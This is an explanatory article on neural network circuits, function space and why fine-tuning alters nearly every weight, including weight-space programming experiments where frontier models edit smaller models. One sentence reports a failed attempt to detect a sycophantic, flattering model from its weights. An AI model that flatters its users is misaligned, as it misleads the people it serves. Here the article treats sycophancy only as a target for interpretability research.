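# Circuits and function space: how dense weight changes relate to what a neural network computes

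## What are a network's weights, its function and its circuits?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this through a long series of simple arithmetic steps that use stored numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Someone who read the weights one by one would learn almost nothing about how the model arrives at an answer.

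Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Its explanations often describe circuits, which are small parts of the network that researchers say do a recognisable job, such as detecting a curve in an image. It is disputed whether circuits capture what a network computes, and the dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing the network's weights, the function they produce, and the circuits meant to describe the steps in between.

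### Networks as graphs

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(b₁x) + a₂·ReLU(b₂x)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron multiplies the input x by its incoming weight b, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight a. With a₁ = 2, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 3 and b₂ = −1, the first neuron gives a nonzero output only for positive inputs and the second only for negative ones, so the network outputs 2x when x is positive and 3|x| when x is negative.

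We can draw this network as a computational graph. Its four nodes are the units (the input, the two neurons and the output), and its four edges are the connections along which one unit passes its result to the next. Each edge has one weight. In a bigger network, a node might be a single neuron or a block of thousands. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that what a node stands for depends partly on the architecture and partly on the granularity the user chooses.

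Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

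h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after the layer and h′_ℓ is the stream partway through, once the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step.) Applied from the first layer to the last, it makes the final stream equal to the original token vectors plus everything that any layer added along the way. A last matrix turns the stream into one score per possible next token, the logits, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

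The attention part has several heads that move information between positions. Each head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more the head takes from that position. The head then adds this mixture to the current stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. It is the two-neuron network above, but with vectors instead of single numbers and thousands of hidden neurons instead of two.

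Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this additive structure extends to individual attention heads. The usual textbook formula obscures this by stacking the outputs of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but the result is algebraically the same as running each head alone and summing the outputs. Because every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it, any head or MLP layer can pass information directly to any later one. The natural coarse graph of a transformer therefore has heads and MLP layers as nodes, with an edge from each node to every later one.

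### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

The founding claims about circuits come from work on image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the fundamental units of a network are features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers its neurons output on a given input). It also proposed that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The group called these claims "deliberately speculative". Their best example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image network. The weights leading into a detector from earlier, cruder curve detectors are positive along the line of the curve, and detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. To test this reading, the group used it to set all the weights by hand, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.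 This is good evidence for the reading because the test could easily have failed, although many smaller weights in the circuit remained unexplained.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers, starting with toy models that had one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Their best-known finding is the induction circuit. Suppose the text is A B C A B, and the model should continue with C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position holding C because of that information, and raises the score of C as the next token. Both heads are needed. As a graph, the circuit consists of two nodes, the edge between them, and the paths connecting them to the input tokens and the output logits.

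More formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) also requires it to contain at least one path from input to output. The subgraph computes a function of its own only once a researcher has chosen what to put in place of the missing parts. Ablation means removing a part of a network, or replacing its output, to see what depends on it. The researcher can replace the output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input, such as the same sentence with another name in it. These replacements test different things. For example, if a neuron's output stays near 5, its small variations carry little information, but setting it to zero may disrupt everything downstream.

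Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation, or the part of the network it names, reproduces what the whole network does. Researchers usually test a circuit's sufficiency by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains, and its necessity by ablating the circuit itself and checking whether the behaviour disappears. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies both tests to a circuit of 11 neurons that promotes one token. The token kept 0.95 of its normal probability when only the circuit was running, and 0.2 when only the circuit was removed, where a perfect circuit would have left 0. The 11 neurons are therefore nearly sufficient, but something outside them also promotes the token. This is a good result by the field's standards, since according to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically account for 60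 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Parameter space and function space

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point, and the space of all such points is called parameter space. It has four dimensions for the two-neuron network and seven billion for a model with seven billion weights. The obvious distance between two settings θ and θ′ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights.

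In function space, each point is one mapping from inputs to outputs, however a network implements it. A distance here has to compare outputs. For language models, whose outputs are probability distributions, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over a stated set S of inputs:

D(θ, θ′) = average over x in S of Σ_y p_θ(y|x) · log( p_θ(y|x) / p_θ′(y|x) )

where p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to next token y after text x. The average is zero exactly when the two models give the same probabilities on every input in S. It is not quite a distance in the strict sense, because the order of the models matters. If one model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens and another splits it 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037 in one direction and 0.044 in the other. The choice of S matters more. Two models can agree on every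 news article and part ways on computer code, so "the same function" always means the same over some range of inputs.

Two settings of a network's weights can be far apart and still compute the same function. For example, a single neuron f(x) = a·ReLU(bx) could have (a, b) = (1, 1) or (0.01, 100). When b is positive, ReLU(bx) = b·ReLU(x), so the function depends only on the product ab. Both settings therefore return x for positive x and 0 otherwise, although the Euclidean distance between them is about 99. The same change in weights can also change the function by different amounts. Adding 0.01 to a increases the output by 1% in the first setting and doubles it in the second.

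Reordering the neurons in a layer also changes the weights without changing the function. In the two-neuron network above, swapping the neurons, each with its own incoming and outgoing weight, changes the list (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) from (2, 1, 3, −1) to (3, −1, 2, 1). The two lists are a Euclidean distance of about 3.2 apart, but the sum of the two terms is the same. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways.

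Mathematicians call these transformations parameter-space symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them for most common components. In the standard attention formula, one can multiply a head's query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key weights without changing any query-key score. For a head with 64 query dimensions, these interchangeable settings form a 4,096-dimensional family. The axes of the residual stream also have no special standing, as Elhage and colleagues noted. If one rotates the whole stream, and rotates every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves as before. The hidden layer of an MLP, by contrast, does have special axes, its neurons, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Researchers call this a privileged basis.

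Any setting of the weights, then, can be changed in some directions without changing the function. To account for this, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) merges all equivalent settings into one point before measuring anything. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the underlying rule that any quantity that changes under an exact function-preserving transformation is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the learned function. The size of an individual weight and the number of weights that differ between two versions of a model both change under such transformations, so they are properties of the parameters.

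A circuit is part of the network's graph, but its faithfulness is measured in function space, by comparing its outputs with the full model's. Méloux and colleagues define a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full model's or, when the inputs have been perturbed, use the KL divergence between the two outputs.

### Dense, sparse and low-rank changes

Suppose further training changes a weight matrix W to W + ΔW. The change is dense if it alters most of the individual weights, however slightly and whether or not the network's outputs change. For example, multiplying each hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by its own positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, can alter every one of those weights without changing the function. Weight changes that do alter behaviour are usually dense too, even when the change in behaviour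 is small.

A sparse change alters few weights. This is convenient for interpretability because each altered weight is an edge in a neuron-level graph, so one can list the edges. But the number of altered weights depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we change one entry of a matrix that reads from the residual stream. In a rotated version of the model, which behaves identically to the original both before and after the change, the same change generally alters a whole row.

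A low-rank change to a weight matrix W is a sum of a few rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix has the form u·vᵀ, where u and v are vectors and the entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. Adding it to W changes the output on input x by u·(v·x), which is u scaled by how strongly x points along v. If x is at right angles to v, the output doesn't change. The density of a change, meaning the share of entries it alters, doesn't determine its rank. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-one change can alter all million entries, even though 2,000 numbers describe it fully. Changing only the thousand entries on the diagonal alters 0.1% of the matrix but has the highest possible rank. Rotating the axes can change the density but not the rank.

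Superposition means representing or computing more features than there are neurons, by using overlapping directions. Three features can share two neurons if their directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. When exactly one feature is present at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU sets to zero, so the readout is perfect. When two are present at once, each reads only ½, so the scheme suits features that rarely occur together. Olah and colleagues found an apparent example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Larger layers can fit many more features this way, because a space of n dimensions has at most n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Superposition would explain why single neurons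 so often respond to unrelated things. In large language models, however, it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, since such neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

### Two views of what circuits are

On one view, circuits are the parts from which a model's computation is built. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, statements about a whole model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits, each small enough to check by editing weights and seeing whether the predicted change follows. Few researchers who hold this view today would defend neurons or attention heads as the right parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how to carve a network "at its joints", and argue that the architecture's own components are poor candidates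 because both heads and neurons respond to several unrelated things. Goodfire, an interpretability company, looks for the right divisions in the weights, and describes a network in terms of the parameters it uses on each input. These researchers use very different methods, but they all expect that there is a right way to divide a network, whether or not anyone has found it yet.

The opposing view treats a network as a function that many different graphs could produce, and a circuit as one of many descriptions of something that has no privileged parts. Computer science has long distinguished an algorithm from the function it computes, and *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) draws this distinction because a single function can have more than one algorithmic representation. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) goes further and describes training in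 terms of patterns over the whole range of inputs, without reference to neurons, heads or circuits. Supporters of this view can point to three findings. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits for one behaviour in tiny networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found equally accurate networks whose circuits differ in size. Bayat Makou's *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found differently shaped circuits that do the same computation. A circuit can still be a useful description of a network even if it is not the only correct one.

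Of the symmetries described above, rescaling and reordering give the second view little support. Zeroing the neuron removes the same contribution from the output whether its weights are (1, 1) or (0.01, 100), so someone who thinks of circuits as parts can fairly say that this is one circuit written in different units. Duplication is harder to reconcile with that position. Replacing the neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, keeps the function the same, but ablating one copy now removes only half the contribution. Adding a pair of neurons that compute 5·ReLU(x) and −5·ReLU(x) also leaves the function unchanged, but ablating either one changes the output greatly. The result of an ablation is therefore a fact about the implementation that the function alone does not determine.

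Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied how far this freedom extends in networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of symmetries acts on the hidden activations in only three ways, by adding, duplicating or scaling features. As a result, two networks with the same function can have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between their internal responses, and networks with different functions can have highly correlated ones. The same work also gives the first view some support. Under stated conditions, the ambiguity disappears if one considers only the settings that produce a function with the smallest weights, in a suitable sense. Each feature's prominence inside the network then matches its contribution to the output. This does not establish whether training a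 large model selects such settings.

Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Editing a particular model requires facts about its implementation, including any duplicated neurons, but someone who only wants to predict the model's answers may not care which of several equivalent explanations is in use. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or allow control over it. The claim that circuits are the parts of a model requires more than this. It requires identifiability, which means that the evidence and the criteria researchers have chosen must single out one explanation, apart from harmless changes of scale and order.

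## Why can a small change in behaviour alter almost every weight?

Developers often adapt a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This usually alters nearly all of the model's weights, even when the developers want to change only a few of its answers. That seems odd if each behaviour depends on its own small circuit, because training could then change only that circuit's weights. Most of the explanation is linear algebra, and it applies even to one layer and one input.

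### Changing one output of one layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and outputs Wx. Suppose we want to add a vector d to the output on x without changing the output on any input at right angles to x. The weight change ΔW must then turn x into d and every vector at right angles to x into zero. Since every input is a multiple of x plus a vector at right angles to it, only one matrix will do:

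ΔW = d xᵀ / ‖x‖²

The weight in row i and column j changes by dᵢxⱼ/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x. This change is zero only if dᵢ or xⱼ is zero.

If the input is x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and the output must change by d = (1, −1, 1, −1), then ‖x‖² = 4, so every weight in rows 1 and 3 rises by 0.25 and every weight in rows 2 and 4 falls by 0.25. All 16 weights change, but the weight change has rank one because it depends only on the input's component along x and alters the output only along d.

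A sparser change would also work on x. Adding d to the first column of W alters four weights by 1 each, and since the first entry of x is 1, the output on x changes by d. (At least four weights must change, because each of the four outputs has its own row.) But the effect of this change depends only on the first entry of the input. It adds d to the output on (1, −1, 0, 0), which is at right angles to x, whereas the 16-weight change leaves that output unchanged. On (2, 0, 0, 0), which has the same length as x, it adds 2d, where the 16-weight change adds d/2. The sparse change is also twice as large in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries.

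Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that among all changes that add d to the output on x, the formula gives the one with the smallest Frobenius norm. Any part of a row of the change at right angles to x makes the row longer without affecting the output on x, so the shortest row has no such part. They were studying in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and showed that deleting the examples and changing the first MLP matrix by this formula gives the same output as keeping them. In their version, x is what the attention layer outputs without the examples, and d is the effect of the examples on what the MLP matrix computes. Adding a few lines to a prompt can therefore be equivalent, at one token, to altering every weight in a matrix, although the model never performs this update and the matrix needed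 is different for each token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result, and the update again had rank one.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, produces changes of the same form. For one input, the gradient of the error with respect to W is g xᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. If the error is half the squared distance to the desired output, one step of size 1/‖x‖² gives ΔW. A weight stays the same only if its input or the gradient at its output is exactly zero. That happens when a ReLU neuron is off, but the entries of a transformer's residual stream are almost never exactly zero. The individual changes can be tiny. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, if every entry of x is 1 and every entry of d is 1 or −1, about 16.8 million weights change by about 0.00024 each.

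The dense change has side effects too. On x′ = (1, 1, 1, −1), which differs from x in one entry, the output moves by d/2. In general it moves by d times (x·x′)/‖x‖², so an input is unaffected only if it is at right angles to x. When editing a real model, the inputs that the layer actually receives matter more than all the inputs at right angles to x. A well-known method for editing facts, by Meng and colleagues, therefore estimates the covariance matrix C of those received inputs and uses C⁻¹x in place of x as the direction the change responds to. On average, this disturbs the outputs on typical inputs as little as possible.

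*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares this method with another way of adding an association to a transformer. Meng and colleagues' rank-one update changes weights across the whole layer, while the alternative puts the association into one spare unit and raises the loss on held-out text by a quarter of a percent. The rank-one update needs a sample of text and a gradient calculation, and the alternative uses up a unit. The comparison shows that the number of weights an association occupies depends partly on the method used to add it.

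### Changing several outputs of a whole network

A whole network is not linear, but small changes to its weights have nearly linear effects. As *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* explains, one can fix the inputs and treat the network as a function of its parameters. Suppose we want to change m output numbers, which may come from different inputs, and collect them in a vector f. If the network has n weights θ, then for a small change Δθ,

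f(θ + Δθ) ≈ f(θ) + J Δθ

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Row i is the gradient of output i, which gives the rate at which that output changes with each weight. To achieve a desired change Δf we need J Δθ = Δf. This gives m equations in n unknowns, and n is usually far larger than m, so there are infinitely many solutions.

To find the smallest, split any solution into two parts, Δθ = Jᵀc + z. The first part is a combination of the m gradients, with the coefficients in c. The second part, z, is at right angles to all of them, so Jz = 0. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of Δθ is the squared length of Jᵀc plus that of z. Since z adds length and does nothing for the outputs, the smallest solution has z = 0. That leaves JJᵀc = Δf, and therefore

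Δθ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Δf

The inverse exists if J has full row rank, meaning that no output's gradient is a linear combination of the others. For one linear layer and one input, the formula reduces to ΔW = d xᵀ/‖x‖².

The smallest change is thus a weighted sum of m gradient vectors, each of which is usually dense. The gradient at a weight is the activation entering it times the effect of its output on the result, summed over the places where the network uses the weight. In a transformer, both factors are nonzero for most weights, though the embedding vectors of tokens that don't appear in the text are an exception. Changing even one output number, such as the log-probability of one answer, therefore spreads a small change over every layer. This may explain why fine-tuning alters almost every weight, since training adds up dense gradients and nothing in the usual procedure favours leaving a weight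 exactly unchanged.

A dense change isn't necessary if J has full row rank. J then has m linearly independent columns, and changing only the m corresponding weights can produce the same Δf to first order. In the example above, m is 4 and the sparse change altered four weights. A sparse change may have to be large, though, and it may disturb other outputs more than a dense one would.

To first order, a weight change leaves the m chosen outputs unchanged if and only if it is at right angles to all m gradients. For a model with seven billion weights and 1,000 chosen outputs, such changes fill a space of 6,999,999,000 dimensions. These changes need only preserve the chosen outputs to first order, whereas the symmetries of the previous section preserve every output exactly. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) assumes that, for any given input,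 many directions in parameter space play no part in the computation. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) gives an example in which this freedom extends to large weight changes. A small classifier still labelled every point the same way after a large move along directions in which the training loss was nearly flat, but a move about a hundredth of that size along steep directions changed its labels.

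To protect an output, one can add it to f with a desired change of zero. Suppose the four outputs on x′ = (1, 1, 1, −1) must stay the same while those on x = (1, 1, 1, 1) change by d. The smallest weight change that does this is d multiplied by the row (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2), which adds d on x and nothing on x′. It is no sparser than the change without protection, since it still alters all 16 weights, and it is about 15% larger.

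### What counts as one change, and as many weights

In the argument, m is the number of changes in behaviour, and it depends on which outputs one chooses to list. Suppose a developer wants a model to give a different ten-token answer to one question, and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 150,000. Then m is 1 if only the log-probability of the new answer matters, but 1.5 million if the developer specifies every logit at every position. A general instruction, such as answering politely, covers an unlimited number of inputs. Even a change described as a single change on x also alters the output on every input that is not at right angles to x.

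One direction can correspond to several changes in behaviour, so counting directions instead of outputs doesn't settle the matter either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to the model's activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one. These experiments concern activations, not weights, and Hewitt chose the vectors to produce these effects.

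Counting altered weights has a similar problem, because the count depends on the axes. In the 4-by-4 example, if the first input axis lies along x and the first output axis lies along d, the change that altered all 16 weights has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. More generally, a change of rank r has only r nonzero entries in suitably rotated input and output axes. The neurons of an MLP are fixed axes, though, so a change that is dense across them involves many neurons, although it can still consist of one simple pattern.

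A list of the weights that training altered can therefore make a circuit look more complicated than it is. In a neuron-level graph, all 16 weights would be edges of the circuit, although one input direction and one output direction describe the entire change. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a mechanism as a vector in parameter space partly because such a vector can cover a computation distributed over many components. The choice of basis also affects how dense a network looks before training changes it. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows that when some activations in a dense ReLU network are redundant, rewriting the network in a different basis can remove interactions between layers.

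The rank of a weight change doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it doesn't measure how many behaviours changed. In the model-editing tests in *Behemoth* (2026), weight changes of quite different rank had similar results. According to *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), real fine-tuning updates strictly have full rank, so calling one low-rank always means ignoring its smaller parts.

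### When training changes the features

The minimum-norm formula assumes that J stays constant as the weights change. A network with two weights and the output f = a·b·x shows when this is reasonable. Let x = 1 and a = b = 1, so that f = 1, and suppose we want f = 1.1. The formula raises each weight by 0.05, which gives 1.1025, close to the target. If we instead start from a = b = 0.1, where f = 0.01, and want f = 1, the formula raises each weight by 4.95, which gives 25.5. It overshoots because the gradient with respect to a is b, and b grows to about 50 times the value used to calculate the step.

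The m-by-m matrix JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two outputs is the dot product of their gradients, and this measures how much a gradient step that raises one of them also raises the other. (For the linear layer, the entry for the same output on x and x′ is x·x′ = 2, and for x with itself it is 4, hence the side effect of d/2.) In networks that are much wider than they are deep, with initial weights scaled by one over the square root of the width, the kernel barely changes during training. The trained network then approximately computes

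f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels, and K for the kernel at the start of training. The formula leaves out the network's initial outputs. It is the minimum-norm solution again, but it gives the resulting function instead of the weights.

In this regime, training changes almost every weight, but only by a tiny amount. In a layer of a million neurons, each outgoing weight may need to move by only about a thousandth of its usual size to change the output by a normal amount. The network keeps the features it had at random initialisation and only learns how to combine them. In most practical training, features do change, and *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* notes that realistic models are usually outside this regime.

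The linear argument is a reasonable first approximation for a short fine-tuning run but a bad one for a model's whole training history. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reviews earlier findings that successful fine-tuning stays close to the original weights and changes a model's features only modestly. Over a long pretraining run, however, the space of gradients shifts substantially.

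Part of the argument still holds when the approximation fails. Each training step still adds a dense gradient, and the sum of many dense gradients will change almost every weight. But the gradients at step 1,000 differ from those at step 1, so the total change need not be a combination of m vectors that could be computed at the start.

### Large effects from a few weights

Changing very few weights transformed a model's behaviour in a case reported by MIT researchers in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of smaller networks and asked it to interpret, repair or write them without any training, which they call weight-space programming. For their best-known experiment, they asked Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's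 score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning. As Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It ran the model on them and took the difference between the average residual streams as a "loop direction" u. It then edited the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. Each column w of such a matrix holds the outgoing weights of one neuron, and Astra replaced it with

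w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the neuron writes nothing along u. The final edit used α = 6 on only 64 neurons in each layer, making each one push against the loop with five times its original strength. Each neuron has 1,024 outgoing weights, so the edit changed about 131,000 weights.

Every edited column changes by a multiple of u, so the change in each layer has rank one, as in the 4-by-4 example. If u were one of the axes of the residual stream, the whole edit would change only 128 weights. The direction of the edit mattered far more than the number of weights it changed. A much denser edit to all 3,584 neurons in both layers (over seven million weights), with α = 3, raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 48%, compared with 55% for the final edit. A random direction gave 12.5%.

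Barry then made the edit even sparser by using an optimisation method that minimises the sum of the absolute changes per neuron, instead of the sum of squares that the minimum-norm formula minimises. For example, if a layer has one output and the edit must add 1 to it on x = (2, 1, 1, 1), minimising the sum of squares changes all four weights, by 2/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7, while minimising the sum of absolute values changes only the first, by 1/2. Using Astra's direction and eight neurons per layer, and so changing about an eighth as many weights, Barry got 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests.

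Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, object to calling this native weight editing. They point out that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, which pushes the activations along a fixed direction, here with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. The equivalence is mathematically correct, and it explains why editing so few weights was enough, since the behaviour depended heavily on one direction.

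The large jump in the score is also partly due to how a language model generates text. Each token depends on the previous ones, so the effects of a small change at every step can add up. If a model had a 0.1% chance of leaving a loop at each token, independently of earlier tokens, it would leave within 5,000 tokens more than 99% of the time. An analysis of four recorded loops in TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* is consistent with this. The share of tokens inside the loops with a probability below 90% rose from 0.4% with the original weights to 15.9% with the edited weights. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%.

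In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers the Qwen result one of the well-measured results from the eight experiments, because the team released its full logs and tested the edited model on many problems. Maier also considers the repair of a failing game controller well measured. After Astra altered 3.5% of the controller's weights, it succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. The scores of the game-playing networks that Astra wrote from nothing are also well measured, but Maier notes that those networks implement algorithms Astra designed, so they are little evidence of whether it understands trained weights. The evidence that Astra can tell what a network was trained for is much weaker. It named four games and three shapes correctly, but the labelled input layout of the games provided strong clues. It failed in all four attempts to identify a sycophantic (flattering) model from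 the weights alone.

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Each budget of test passes through the model had only one run, so Maier could not tell how much a second run would differ. With 25 passes, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%.

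Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on the number of passes, but Claude edited entirely different weights. It rescaled the model's final normalisation, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and adjusted the logits of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. The normalisation has one weight for each of the residual stream's 1,024 dimensions, and rescaling it alone raised the score to about 21%. Someone using these edits to find the part responsible for loops would have found an internal direction in the original study and the output layer in Kundu's. The edited models may behave differently on some inputs, but the improvement in the score doesn't identify a location in the weights.

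*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) did not allow Claude's approach in its own experiments. Its editing tool blocked any change to the final normalisation or the output layer, and the prompt called for edits based on an understanding of what goes wrong inside the network.

The loop edits don't show whether a sparse edit can also teach a model a task that developers would normally teach by fine-tuning. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested this by having language models edit weaker ones. The runs that finished matched fine-tuning, and the sparsest of them changed only a few thousand weights. On a model with seven billion weights, the six completed edits averaged 89.7%, against 73.0% for LoRA, a method that trains only a low-rank change to each matrix. But the editors had an advantage because they already knew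 things about the tasks. When they could use only the sixteen examples provided, only the strongest editor stayed close to fine-tuning. The study concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy". So for at least some tasks, fine-tuning makes dense changes because of how gradient descent searches, not because the behaviour requires them.

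## What changes inside a language model when it is fine-tuned?

Researchers can study what fine-tuning did to a model by counting the weights that changed, computing the rank of the change to each weight matrix, or comparing the model's circuits before and after. The same training run can look very different depending on the measurement. An update that changes few weights can have the highest possible rank, and a rank-one update can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

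The results also depend on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For reasoning models, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is right.

### How many weights change

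*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models with the versions they were trained from. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged, which fits the argument of the previous section. Reinforcement learning, defined broadly to include methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, left between 68.5% and 96.0% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The changes were spread over the whole model, with a similar share of the weights changed in nearly every matrix.

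They then repeated two of the training runs, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on the tests as the originals. More than 90% of their weights matched the originals' to within 0.00001, and all matched to within 0.0001. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. These results seem encouraging for anyone hoping to find a new behaviour in a small part of a network.

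Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning leaves most weights unchanged, the main cause is training on text the model was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Their counts depend on the tolerance they chose, however. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, but many weights in a language model are small enough for a change of that size to matter. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, their highest share of unchanged weights falls from 96.0% to 71.8%, and another falls from 80.8% to 52.5%.

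### Does low precision hide the other changes?

Language models usually run on weights stored in bfloat16 (bf16), a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A typical step of reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the new value rounds back to the old one. About 20 such steps in the same direction would have to be added together before rounding to change the stored weight. Training software therefore normally keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format in which small steps can add up. The model runs on the rounded copy.

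Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stay the same. They could predict from the sizes of the weights and steps alone that rounding would hide 95 to 98% of the changes.

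The most direct test compares the same training step in several number formats, as Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did in *SparseRL-Sync* for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. An average step changed 99.46% of the weights in float32, but only 0.61% still differed after conversion to bf16. The figure was 2.43% in a 16-bit format with finer precision and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the explanation over whole training runs by repeating their training in float32. The models performed equally well, and the sparsity disappeared.

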